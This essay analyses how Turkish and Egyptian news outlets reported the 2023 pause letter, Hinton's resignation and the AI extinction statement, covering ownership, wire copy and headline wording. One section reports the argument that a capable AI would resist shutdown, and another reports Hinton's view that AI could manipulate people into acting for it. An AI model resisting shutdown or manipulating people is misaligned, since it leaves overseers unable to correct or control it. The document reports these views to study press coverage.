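# How Turkish and Egyptian media received Western warnings of human extinction from AI

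## The warnings of 2023 and the press in Turkey and Egypt

Between March and May 2023, researchers and company heads, most of them in North America and Britain, issued a series of public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). The first was an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Then Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field, left Google and spoke about the dangers. At the end of May, many of the same people and several heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that named human extinction as a risk. The warnings also reached readers in Turkey and Egypt, where the state owns or strongly influences most of the large news outlets.

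"Extinction risk" here means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became news a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported that it had some 1,100 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released that month. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. In the meantime, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators,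 tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The open letter explicitly did not seek a pause in AI development generally, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market were unaffected. A headline can easily turn the letter's request into a demand to halt AI. The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter either. The nearest passages are questions about machines spreading propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A March 2023 news report in which the signatories warn of extinction therefore adds to what the letter said.

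The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Elon Musk; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two members of the Turkish Academy of Sciences who work abroad, Daron Acemoglu and Erol Gelenbe, also signed. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000. Early lists were unreliable because someone shared the letter before its release date and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The Institute says its own staff wrote the text with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations, so a newspaper that calls it "Musk's letter" overstates his role.

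The Institute offers the letter in Arabic but not in Turkish. An Egyptian editor can now check a report against the Institute's Arabic version, while a Turkish editor has to translate from English or rely on someone else's translation.

### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton's early work on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills from data, underlies today's chatbots. He had not signed the letter. On 1 May 2023, Cade Metz's New York Times article *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023) reported that Hinton, then 75, had resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton corrected the emphasis on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits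 Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). A newspaper could present his resignation as a break with Google or as a wish to speak freely, but only the second matches his own account.

He expected false images and text to leave people unable to tell what was true, worried about jobs, and saw no easy way to keep bad actors from misusing the technology. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

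### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. It also doesn't specify what should be done or who should do it, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out the same day. The signatories compared priorities, and a person can sign such a sentence while thinking extinction very unlikely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), written for journalists, went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which reads as a claim about size.

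Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the statement's brevity on the grounds that longer texts bury the main message and give people small details to object to (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The short statement also attracted people who had stayed away from the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Hinton. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time, and neither did the leaders of Meta, whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

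Meyer also repeated the hype objection, an older complaint that extinction warnings exaggerate AI's power, often in the interest of those who sell it. He thought the lack of detail suited Altman and Amodei because it made their technology look powerful without committing them to anything. The Future of Life Institute had already responded to a similar charge against the pause letter. It said that existing systems were an important development in themselves, and conceded that it might be wrong about more powerful ones.

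### Why a capable system might be hard to stop

The argument behind the warnings concerns AI systems' goals more than malice. Bengio, whose version DW summarised, expected that systems which had mostly pursued goals in closed settings such as chess would soon pursue them by acting in the real world. He listed four ways in which those goals could clash with human interests: a person might order something harmful; a designer might specify a goal badly; a system might adopt intermediate aims that serve its assigned goal but do too much harm; or something like natural selection might favour systems that protect themselves. When a weak system goes wrong, its operators notice and switch it off. But a system that is switched off will not reach its goal, so one that plans well has a reason to prevent this, whatever its goal, and might succeed if it plans better than its operators. Extinction would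 then follow from a conflict that people could no longer win. Each step is open to dispute, and a critic may doubt that such systems are near, that they would have goals in the sense the argument requires, or that anyone would give them the means to act.

### Who controls the news in Turkey and Egypt

The Reuters Institute's *Turkey* (2026) and State Media Monitor's *Egypt* describe the two markets as they stood in mid-2026. The largest holdings are these:

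| Country | Owner or controller | Main outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Demirören Media (private) | Hürriyet, Kanal D, CNN Türk |
| Turkey | Turkuvaz (private) | ATV, A Haber |
| Turkey | Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (state) | Habertürk TV, Bloomberg HT, Show TV |
| Turkey | State institutions | TRT (broadcaster), Anadolu (news agency) |
| Egypt | National Press Authority (state) | Al-Ahram, Al-Akhbar, Al-Gomhuria, the Middle East News Agency |
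| Egypt | National Media Authority (state) | Channel 1, Channel 2, Nile TV, state radio |
| Egypt | United Media Services (company under state control) | Youm7, Al-Watan, ON, CBC, Al-Hayah, DMC, Al Qahera News |

Private owners hold most of Turkey's well-known outlets, and the government influences them largely through money and regulation. According to Daktilo1984 (2026), a Turkish publication, state bank loans financed sales of large media groups, including the one that gave Demirören its titles. Daktilo1984 also reports that opposition parties and opposition-run municipalities finance friendly outlets. The broadcasting regulator, RTÜK, fines critical channels, and Human Rights Watch, in *World Report 2026; Türkiye* (2026), counts RTÜK, TRT, Anadolu and most private television news channels as aligned with the government. Researchers at the University of Perugia cite estimates that about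 90 percent of national outlets are under direct or indirect government influence. That figure depends heavily on what counts as indirect influence, but the assessments all point the same way. Turkey fell from 159th to 163rd of 180 countries in the 2026 press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders (RSF), according to Bianet's *Turkey falls to 163rd in RSF press freedom index* (2026).

Some opposition-leaning and independent outlets survive in Turkey. Sozcü TV and Halk TV still broadcast, and Bianet still publishes. The news site Gazete Duvar was publishing in 2023 but closed in 2025, with falling readership and too little money. The Reuters Institute links changes to search algorithms, especially Google's, to traffic losses of up to 80 percent at independent sites. Such losses leave little money for a science or technology desk.

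Egypt's system is more centralised. The National Press Authority appoints and can dismiss the editors-in-chief of the state newspapers, and it used this power across the national press in April 2024, according to State Media Monitor's *National Press Authority (NPA)* (2026). United Media Services looks like a commercial group but belongs to Eagle Capital, an investment company that independent reporting has tied to Egypt's General Intelligence Service. State Media Monitor's *Egyptian Media Group (EMG)* (2026) therefore classes the group as state-controlled. Businessmen close to the president owned most of the remaining media when RSF (2022) surveyed them. Egypt ranks 169th in the 2026 index.

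Few outlets remain outside these groups. Mada Masr, an online newspaper with an international reputation, has no licence, and its site has been almost continuously inaccessible in Egypt since 2017, according to RSF's *Egypt*. Al Manassa also publishes critical reporting. The Worlds of Journalism Study, which surveys journalists in many countries, describes "small pockets" of independent media in a system that otherwise largely serves to legitimise the regime.

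These assessments concern politics, and none of them deals with technology pages. A Californian laboratory's warning about future machines does not implicate Turkish or Egyptian ministers, so there is no obvious reason to suppress it. Ownership probably matters in more ordinary ways. In December 2025 the outlets of United Media Services jointly announced that they would stop covering social-media influencers, which suggests that one decision can shape coverage across the group. If Youm7 and Al-Watan treat an AI story alike, they may be following a single editorial decision. In Turkey, the state broadcaster TRT and the state news agency Anadolu have a more direct interest in the industry they report on, because they developed a language model, T3AI, with the defence firm Baykar. The project's backers present it as "ethical" AI.

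### News agencies and foreign broadcasters

Few newspapers sent a reporter to interview Hinton at home. The rest relied on wire copy, which is text that an agency such as AP, AFP, Reuters or Anadolu supplies and newspapers print with little change. Anadolu is the largest agency in Turkey and publishes in 13 written languages, according to State Media Monitor's *Anadolu Agency*. The private ANKA News Agency offers itself as an alternative to Anadolu, the state's agency, and published its own results in the elections of May 2023, so "monopoly", the word Media Ownership Monitor used for Anadolu in an older profile, is too strong. In Egypt, the Middle East News Agency belongs to the state press.

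Foreign news changes as these desks translate it. *Journalistic translation in Turkey* (2023), a Boğaziçi University thesis, draws on interviews with people who do this work at Turkish agencies and tests two concepts from translation studies: "transediting", in which one person translates and edits in the same step, and the "journalator", a journalist who routinely translates as part of the job. A journalator can cut, reorder and rephrase a story, and readers see only the result. *News agencies in the context of globalization, case study*, a Marmara University thesis, stresses the global agencies' Arabic departments, which supply the Arab press with text that needs no further translation. Anadolu also has an Arabic department, so a story can reach an Arab newspaper by way of Turkey.

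DW's own report on Hinton misattributed a quotation, though no translation was involved. The report by DW, Germany's foreign broadcaster, credited AFP and Reuters for the text. It said Hinton had told the New York Times that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity". In Metz's article, those words are quoted from the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign.

DW and the BBC run Turkish and Arabic services, which give readers another way to get foreign news and local editors another text to quote. But these services sometimes share sources with other outlets. DW credited AFP, AP and Reuters in its report on the extinction statement, so a Turkish site that cites DW and a rival that cites Reuters may be printing the same agency's sentences.

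### What the available evidence can show

News reports are the plainest evidence. They show what an outlet printed on a given day, which words it used for "extinction" and whom it quoted. They are weak evidence of what the newsroom thought, particularly when the text is wire copy. Ten sites that carry the same agency story count as one text published in ten places.

In content analysis, researchers sort a defined sample of texts into stated categories, which can support claims about proportions. The categories are often frames, the aspects of a subject that a text selects and stresses, such as economic benefit or moral danger. Elhamy and Rasul (2025), in *Framing as a Survival Strategy in Fragile Media Contexts*, coded 770 items from six Egyptian local news sites and found many positive frames built around local elites. They interpret this framing as a way for weak outlets to survive. The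 count holds for those six sites, but the explanation is the researchers' inference. Neither can be applied to Al-Ahram or to coverage of AI without a new sample.

Opinion columns are better evidence of reception, because columnists have to accept, doubt or reject the warning in their own words. Even a dozen columns, however, would not prove that an argument was common in the country, only that somebody there made it. Statements by Turkish and Egyptian scientists are similarly limited as evidence, since they carry expertise but may have reached few readers. Official acts, such as Turkey's signing of the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023, show what a government was willing to endorse but not how the press received the warnings, even where the government owns the press.

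None of this material shows how many people believed the warnings. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 28 percent of respondents in Turkey said they trusted the news overall, and pro-government outlets such as ATV, Sabah and A Haber were less trusted than the opposition broadcasters, so even a warning that appeared in all of them may have persuaded very few people.

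## Turkish news reports of the 2023 warnings

Four reports from three Turkish outlets cover the warnings of spring 2023. One is about the pause letter, one about Hinton and two about the extinction statement. Daily Sabah, the Turkuvaz group's English-language newspaper, published *Risk to society* (2023) on the day the pause letter became news and *Equal risk to nuclear war* (2023) two days after the extinction statement. *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* comes from TRT World, the state broadcaster's English-language channel. *Çok sayıda uzmandan uyarı*, the only report in Turkish, comes from CNN Türk, the Demirören group's news channel.

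| Date | Outlet | Headline | Source credited | Main voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Daily Sabah | "Risk to society: Musk, experts call for halt in giant AI experiments" | AFP | Elon Musk, in the headline |
| About 3 May 2023 | TRT World | "Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions" | AP, named in the text | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; as a critic, Margaret Mitchell |
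| 30 May 2023 or soon after | CNN Türk | "Çok sayıda uzmandan uyarı: Yapay zeka insanlığın yok olmasına yol açabilir" (Warning from many experts: AI could lead to humanity's destruction) | None in the headline or first sentence | The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by office |
| 1 June 2023 | Daily Sabah | "Equal risk to nuclear war: Experts warn of extinction peril from AI" | AP | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger and Bill McKibben; unnamed critics, in paraphrase |

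None of the people quoted is a Turkish scientist, although Acemoglu and Gelenbe signed the pause letter and would have given a Turkish newsroom an easy local angle.

These four texts are a small and lopsided sample. All three outlets belong to the state or to groups that side with the government, and only one of the texts is in Turkish. The sample does not show what Hürriyet, Milliyet, Cumhuriyet, BirGün or T24 published, and their absence from the table does not mean that they ignored the warnings.

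### The pause letter and Hinton in two English-language outlets

Daily Sabah had published an AFP report on the pause letter by 1:52 p.m. on 29 March, with a Paris dateline and a photograph of Musk. The headline named Musk before the unnamed "experts", a prominence that the Future of Life Institute's account of the drafting does not support. It also used "halt", which is stronger than "pause", and omitted the proposed six-month duration. But its phrase "giant AI experiments" comes from the letter's title and preserves part of the letter's limit to the most powerful systems.

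The headline's opening words, "Risk to society", echo the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". Daily Sabah left out "humanity", which made the headline milder, and the headline claimed nothing about extinction. Two months later the same newspaper wrote of "extinction peril", but the signatories of the second text had introduced the word "extinction", so the change is not evidence that the newsroom had grown more alarmed.

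TRT World's report on Hinton dates from about 3 May, when he spoke by video to a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It draws on the AP, probably on the story that Fortune carried that day, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023). TRT World wrote that Hinton had retired from Google "so he could speak more freely", which matches his own account of the resignation.

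The report included a fair amount of Hinton's reasoning about how software could come to threaten people's lives, the kind of explanation that many short reports of the warnings omit. Hinton thought chatbots would learn to manipulate people by training on novels and Machiavelli. Even a system that could not pull levers itself could then get people to pull them. Such a system might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations, he said, "but after that, maybe not". He wished he had a simple remedy to offer but wasn't sure there was one.

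Bengio told the AP that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but that saying "We're doomed" does not help. He described Hinton as a pessimist and himself as more of an optimist, and wanted governments and the public to take both short-term and long-term dangers seriously.

Four weeks before the extinction statement, TRT World also reported a worry that hype about superhuman machines, "which don't exist", was distracting from practical safeguards on products already in use. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticised Hinton for not speaking out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, even after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, a Black researcher who had studied the harms of large language models. Mitchell listed discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography as harms that were happening now, and accused him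 of "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

Her objection is about which dangers matter. TRT World's headline slightly misrepresents this, because saying that scientists "disagree on solutions" seems to imply that they agree on the problem. The article's first sentence more accurately describes them as disagreeing about both what the dangers are and how to prevent them. Even so, TRT World named an opponent of the warning and gave her reasons in early May, while CNN Türk's headline and first sentence on the extinction statement presented all the experts as supporting the warning.

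### How CNN Türk turned a priority into a possibility

In CNN Türk's headline, *yapay zeka* means "artificial intelligence" and *insanlığın yok olması* means "humanity's ceasing to exist". *Yol açmak*, literally "to open a road", means "to lead to" or "to cause". The ending *-abilir* marks the event as possible and can be translated as "can", "could" or "may". "Destruction" is a natural English translation of *yok olması* but a little too strong, since *yok olmak* doesn't imply a destroyer. Turkish has a separate verb, *yok etmek*, meaning "to destroy".

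The grammatical subject of the statement is "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which the signatories say "should be a global priority". They mention the risk only within that subject, as something already given. CNN Türk's headline takes the noun phrase "risk of extinction from AI", makes AI the subject and adds a verb. It leaves out the work of reducing the risk, the demand that governments and others treat this as a priority, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

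The Turkish language did not require the change. A closely translated headline, accurate but rather dull, could begin *yapay zekadan kaynaklanan yok olma riskini azaltmak* ("reducing the risk of extinction arising from AI") and end *küresel bir öncelik olmalı* ("should be a global priority").

CNN Türk's headline presents the possibility of extinction as the experts' warning, which is a fair description of what they were doing. In its first sentence, CNN Türk goes further and reports that many experts have signed a statement "on the subject that" AI could lead to humanity's destruction (*yol açabileceği konusunda*), as if the statement only asserted that possibility. A reader who stopped there would not learn that the signatories wanted anything done.

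The headline isn't false, however. Asking the world to reduce a risk of zero makes no sense, so anyone who signed the statement accepted that extinction was possible. But the headline changes the claim that readers are asked to judge. Someone who thinks extinction quite possible could still refuse to sign because other problems deserve the money first. CNN Türk's headline tells that reader only that extinction is possible, and the suffix *-abilir* doesn't specify a probability.

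Turkish editors could also have used *neslinin tükenmesi* ("the running out of its line"), the usual expression for the extinction of an animal species, which sounds biological. *Yok olma* is broader and also describes the disappearance of things such as languages or forests. In a later item on Hinton, CNN Türk asked whether AI could "bring about the end of humanity" (*İnsanlığın sonunu getirebilir mi*). *Sonunu getirmek* makes AI the agent more directly than *yok olmasına yol açmak* does, but "the end" is vaguer about whether anyone survives. The channel announced in the headline that the probability had risen (*Olasılık arttı!*) but gave Hinton's estimate of up to 20 percent only in the text below. Two items are too few to establish the channel's usual vocabulary, but they show that it used no single fixed term for extinction.

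### The same change in English-language headlines

CNN Türk, or its source, was following English-language journalists. ESET Ireland's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023), a security company's blog post of 31 May, repeated a BBC report that AI could lead to the extinction of humanity, according to experts "including the heads of OpenAI and Google Deepmind". CNN Türk's sentence uses the same verb, names the same two companies in the same order and has the same small "m" in "Deepmind", which the company writes with a capital. It also puts the English abbreviation "AI" in brackets after *yapay zeka*, although the Turkish abbreviation would be YZ. Most likely, somebody translated the BBC report, either at CNN Türk or at another Turkish-language newsroom whose text CNN Türk used. This is an inference, since the phrase was in wide use that week and NBC Philadelphia's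 *Experts Warn of Potential Extinction From A.I* (2023) began with nearly the same words.

NBC Philadelphia, however, reported in its first sentence both that AI may lead to human extinction and that reducing the risks should be a global priority. The sentence was of ordinary length, so lack of space only partly excuses omitting the second claim.

Of ten English-language headlines on the statement, including ESET Ireland's, only one mentioned a global priority. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, an article for the Australian broadcaster ABC, had the risk itself as what "should be a global priority", whereas the signatories meant reducing it. The other nine reported a danger, in wording of varying strength. Most used the noun "risk", as in the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The noun is closer to the original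 than CNN Türk's verb. TribLive's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) dropped both "risk" and "could" and is the most alarming of the ten. CNN Türk's wording falls between these two. The ten headlines were simply those at hand and don't represent the English-language press, but they are enough to rule out the idea that a Turkish newsroom added the drama.

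In their headlines, none of the four Turkish outlets openly doubted the motives behind the warnings. The Los Angeles Times (2023) did so in a 30 May headline, asking whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

### What Daily Sabah changed in the AP's story

Daily Sabah's article of 1 June can be checked more closely because it credits the AP, whose text is available. Daily Sabah printed all 18 paragraphs in the AP's order, without cutting any argument or adding a paragraph. The only substantial changes are to the headline and the first sentence.

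The AP began by reporting that scientists and technology leaders, "including high-level executives at Microsoft and Google", had issued a new warning about the perils AI poses to humankind. The word "extinction" first appeared in the second paragraph, where the AP quoted the statement. Daily Sabah moved the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the opening sentence. It also added that "top artificial intelligence (AI) executives" had "joined experts and professors" in raising that risk, and that the signatories urged policymakers to "equate" it with the threats from pandemics and nuclear war.

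That clause makes two claims that the AP had not made. Daily Sabah named policymakers as the audience, though the statement is addressed to nobody in particular. It also used the word "equate", which has the signatories asking for the risks to count as equal, when they had compared priorities. The headline went further by leaving out the request and describing AI as "Equal risk to nuclear war".

This changes the statement's meaning in a different way from CNN Türk's report, and is harder to defend. The statement implies that AI could cause human extinction, but not that the dangers it lists are equal in size. How much priority a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how many people it would kill, how much anyone can do about it and how much others are already doing.

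The idea that the risks are equal also predates the Turkish reports, since the Center for AI Safety had already compared their sizes in its press release. Fortune's headline for *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) included "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare", and *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, an American newspaper report, described AI as creating "as high a risk of killing off humankind as nuclear war". Roose was more careful, writing in his first sentence that AI "should be considered" a risk on a par with the other two, which at least presents the equality as the signatories' recommendation. Daily Sabah's first sentence is similar to his, but its headline is closer to Fortune's.

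The words "par" and "professors" in Daily Sabah's most prominent sentence do not appear in the AP's text. The desk may have rewritten the AP's sentence freely, but the awkward "equate at par with" and the repeated mention of executives ("top artificial intelligence (AI) executives, including high-level executives") make it look more like two reports combined. If so, the AP credit covers nearly the whole article but not that sentence. This is a small example of the "transediting" that Turkish agency staff described to the Boğaziçi researcher, though here both the source and the result were in English.

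Further down, the edits are minor, and several are inside quotation marks. In the AP's text, Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, sees "a lot of different ways for things to go badly", while Daily Sabah has "many different ways". Hendrycks's "various different fields" became "various fields". None of the edits alters the sense, and most are the kind a grammar checker proposes. Some may be the AP's own, since its wording varied between outlets. *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, for instance, ends its second paragraph with "said the statement posted online", where Daily Sabah has "the statement said".

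The text Daily Sabah left unchanged is more informative about reception. Daily Sabah kept the hype objection in the tenth paragraph, in the AP's words, along with the complaint that such warnings distract from regulating present harms. An editor who wanted only to alarm readers could easily have cut that paragraph. But the objection gets a single sentence and no named critic, and Hendrycks answers it over the next three paragraphs. He said society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" while preparing for later catastrophes, and he compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before there was a bomb. He also said nobody was claiming that GPT-4 or ChatGPT caused such dangers today.

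Daily Sabah also kept Krueger's comments intact. He said AI systems do not need to be conscious or set their own goals to threaten humanity, and he called extinction by systems that escape control historically the most controversial of the risks. Readers who went past the headline could therefore learn that the signatories disagreed about which dangers were likely, that they proposed no specific remedy and that critics suspected the companies' motives.

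### Whether political side made a difference

The 2023 reports cannot settle this, because none came from an opposition outlet. Coverage on the government's side varied considerably. Within a month, the state-run TRT World stressed disagreement among scientists, a Demirören channel led with humanity's destruction and a Turkuvaz newspaper compared AI with nuclear war. Politics does not explain this variety well. TRT World was covering a different event from the other two, and the AP story it used already included a critic. The differences between the other two reports, both on the extinction statement, largely match differences between their probable sources.

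A case from September 2026 gives some idea of how newspapers across the political divide cover such warnings. NBC reported that Hinton had briefed members of the US Congress at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Sözcü, which strongly opposes the government, and Ekonomim, a business daily, then printed almost the same Turkish text under the headlines *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanından yapay zeka uyarısı* and *Nobel ödüllü Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*. The quotations and the phrases that introduce the speakers match word for word. Since Hinton and the members of Congress spoke English, two translators working separately would hardly have produced identical Turkish. Both newspapers must have used the same translation, very probably an agency's.

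A few weeks later, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*, from the state broadcaster TRT Haber, covered an interview Hinton had given to the Guardian. It ended with his September remark, in the same long Turkish clause that Sözcü had printed. Hinton warned that perhaps only a year remained to put safety measures in place before people lost control completely. The Turkish phrase for losing control completely, *kontrolü tamamen kaybetmek*, describes existential risk in the wider sense and does not mention death.

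TRT Haber reported his warning without softening it. Its headline was his remark that it might have been better if AI had never been developed, and the article included his call for binding rules and independent inspection of models before release. This may have been inconvenient for the broadcaster, whose parent organisation helped to build a Turkish language model.

The newspapers' own work was mainly in the headlines. Sözcü, an opposition paper, and Ekonomim, a business daily, ran the same article, but Ekonomim's headline was more alarming. Sözcü quoted Hinton as saying that *perhaps* we have only one year left (*Belki sadece bir yılımız kaldı*), while Ekonomim removed the "perhaps" and stated that only one year was left. Both headlines omitted that the year was for putting safeguards in place, so a hurried reader could think humanity had only one year left.

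One shared translation in 2026 is weak evidence about 2023, when the subject was newer and newsrooms may have handled it differently. But if Sözcü, Ekonomim and TRT Haber could all take the same sentence about losing control of AI from a common source, political agreement is a less likely explanation for Turkish outlets reporting a foreign scientist's warning in the same words.

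## Egyptian news reports of the 2023 warnings

Three Egyptian reports from the spring of 2023, all in English, cover the warnings. The earliest is *Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4* (2023) in the Egyptian Gazette, a daily founded in 1880 and owned by El Tahrir, the state publishing house that also publishes Al-Gomhuria. The other two are short items in EnterpriseAM, a morning newsletter for business readers, which covered the pause letter at the end of March (EnterpriseAM, 2023) and the extinction statement the morning after its release.

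| Date | Outlet | Headline | Source credited | Quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Egyptian Gazette | "Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" | "News Wires" | The letter; Gary Marcus |
| 30 March 2023 | EnterpriseAM | "AI makers are starting to get scared of the AI they're making" | None | The letter |
| 31 May 2023 | EnterpriseAM | "Create a super intelligent AI and it could be curtains for humanity" | None | The statement |

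The March newsletter is undated, but its greeting includes the phrase "last day of 1Q 2023", which fits Thursday 30 March, the last working day of the quarter in Egypt. None of the three reports quotes an Egyptian, and none is devoted to Hinton's departure.

Coverage in two English-language outlets is almost no evidence of how the Arabic press reported the warnings. Searches for coverage by Youm7, Al-Ahram, its English site Ahram Online and Al-Masry Al-Youm found none of their pages, but the search index favours English. The searches did not cover Al-Akhbar, Al-Shorouk, Al-Watan, Mada Masr or the evening talk shows, whose clips the newspapers summarise. News agencies were sending the stories to their subscribers, so it would be surprising if all of these outlets had ignored them. The lack of results probably reflects the limits of the search more than a lack of coverage.

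### What the Egyptian Gazette took from Reuters

The Egyptian Gazette printed a Reuters story and kept its San Francisco dateline. The story names the agency only in a remark that a Future of Life Institute spokesperson had "told Reuters" something. TechCentral, a South African technology site, published *Musk, other experts urge pause on AI development* (2023) the same day under the byline "Agency Staff", and that article opens with the same sentence.

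That sentence gives the length of the pause, the activity that would stop and the GPT-4 threshold. The Egyptian headline left out only the length. TechCentral reported that the signatories wanted a pause on "AI development", which the letter explicitly did not call for, and Daily Sabah, working from AFP, wrote of a "halt in giant AI experiments". The Egyptian headline is the most exact of the three, although the agency may have supplied it.

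The second paragraph is less precise. It says the signatories want a pause on "advanced AI development" until independent experts have audited shared safety rules, which could take years. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, during which the rules would be written. A reader of both paragraphs cannot tell whether the pause would end after six months or only once the rules were ready. The confusion probably came from the agency's text, and the Cairo desk did not correct it.

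The article mentions "potential risks to society and humanity" once and then describes them as economic and political disruptions. It connects the letter with a warning about phishing, disinformation and cybercrime that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had issued two days earlier. It omits the letter's question about nonhuman minds that might replace people. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who had signed, found the letter imperfect but right in spirit. He complained that the big companies were becoming secretive, which made it hard for society to defend itself against any harm. An Egyptian reader would have thought the letter was about regulation, crime and corporate secrecy, and would have had little reason to think of machines beyond human control.

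The article mentions no opponents of the letter. It reports that Altman did not sign, the closest it comes to dissent, but gives no reason because OpenAI had not responded to Reuters. So it does not include the objection that such warnings are hype, which Daily Sabah carried from the AP two months later.

The article shows that one state newspaper ran a foreign warning about AI without softening it or adding an official's reassurance. It is weak evidence that anyone at the paper had considered the argument, because the editors filed it under Technology and added no local material.

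### EnterpriseAM on the pause letter

EnterpriseAM's staff retell foreign news in their own chatty English, so their wording is better evidence of reception than the wire copy. It is still not quite evidence of what Egyptians thought, because the company hires both Egyptian and foreign journalists. EnterpriseAM says it has more than 250,000 daily readers, including executives, ministers, diplomats and investors. These readers have some influence over what Egypt does about AI, but they are hardly typical newspaper readers.

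Of the three signatories EnterpriseAM named, only Musk fits the March headline about AI makers getting scared of their own product. The newsletter wrote that Musk, Wozniak, Harari and about a thousand others were "demanding a temporary freeze on the development of AI systems", which is much broader than what the letter requested. The next sentence narrowed this to "ChatGPT-like programs". EnterpriseAM did not report that the pause was to last at least six months or that it concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

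EnterpriseAM also quoted the letter as warning that "human-competitive intelligence" could cause "dramatic economic and political disruptions". Both phrases are in the letter, but not together. The letter links human-competitive intelligence to "profound risks to society and humanity". It mentions the disruptions later, in a passage on the institutions society will need to cope with them, and says that AI *will* cause them. By joining the phrases, the newsletter replaced the letter's most serious claim with a milder one.

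The newsletter's quotation from the letter stops after the word "disruptions", leaving out the bracketed phrase "(especially to democracy)". In Egypt such an omission is bound to look like caution, but the omission alone can't show whether the editor was being cautious or just shortening a long sentence. The bracket is a natural place to stop, and the Reuters text also mentioned economic and political disruptions without mentioning democracy.

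The rest of the item was about work. EnterpriseAM wrote that some people feared AI would wipe out millions of jobs, while others, such as Bill Gates and the columnist Tom Friedman, saw the next great leap for the species. Directly below, under the label "Sign of the times", it reported that GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for programmers, had dismissed nearly all its engineers in India. It gave a weak economy as the reason, but added that a growing number of programmers worried about AI taking future jobs, so a reader could easily connect the dismissals with the letter.

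EnterpriseAM did not discuss how chatbots might affect outsourced work in Egypt, although the same issue reported that a property developer in Cairo was negotiating with a large international outsourcing company.

### EnterpriseAM on the extinction statement

Two months later, EnterpriseAM wrote more openly about human extinction. Its headline on 31 May said that creating a superintelligent AI "could be curtains for humanity". The first sentence said that more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had warned that "the rapid development of increasingly sophisticated AI poses a threat to humanity". The statement they signed mentions neither superintelligence nor the speed of development, but EnterpriseAM then quoted it in full. Its readers, unlike those who read only CNN Türk's first sentence, could therefore see that the signatories were asking for reducing the risk to be made a priority.

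Unlike CNN Türk's headline, this one also makes the danger to humanity conditional on somebody creating a superintelligent system. The argument behind the warnings concerns future systems more than ChatGPT, so this wording matches it better than a bare claim that AI could lead to extinction.

EnterpriseAM credited no source, but the New York Times is a likely one, since Roose had given the same number and the same three groups, "more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers". AFP instead described the signatories as "dozens of specialists" in a report that the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed as *AI poses ‘extinction’ risk, say experts* (2023). If the newsletter did use the New York Times, it removed a hedge by changing Roose's statement that the technology "might one day pose" a threat to say that it "poses" one.

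AFP's report would have given an Egyptian editor a more faithful opening. It begins with the demand that global leaders work to reduce "the risk of extinction", and The Star kept the word "extinction" in quotation marks in its headline. Like Daily Sabah, however, AFP specified who should act, which the original warning did not.

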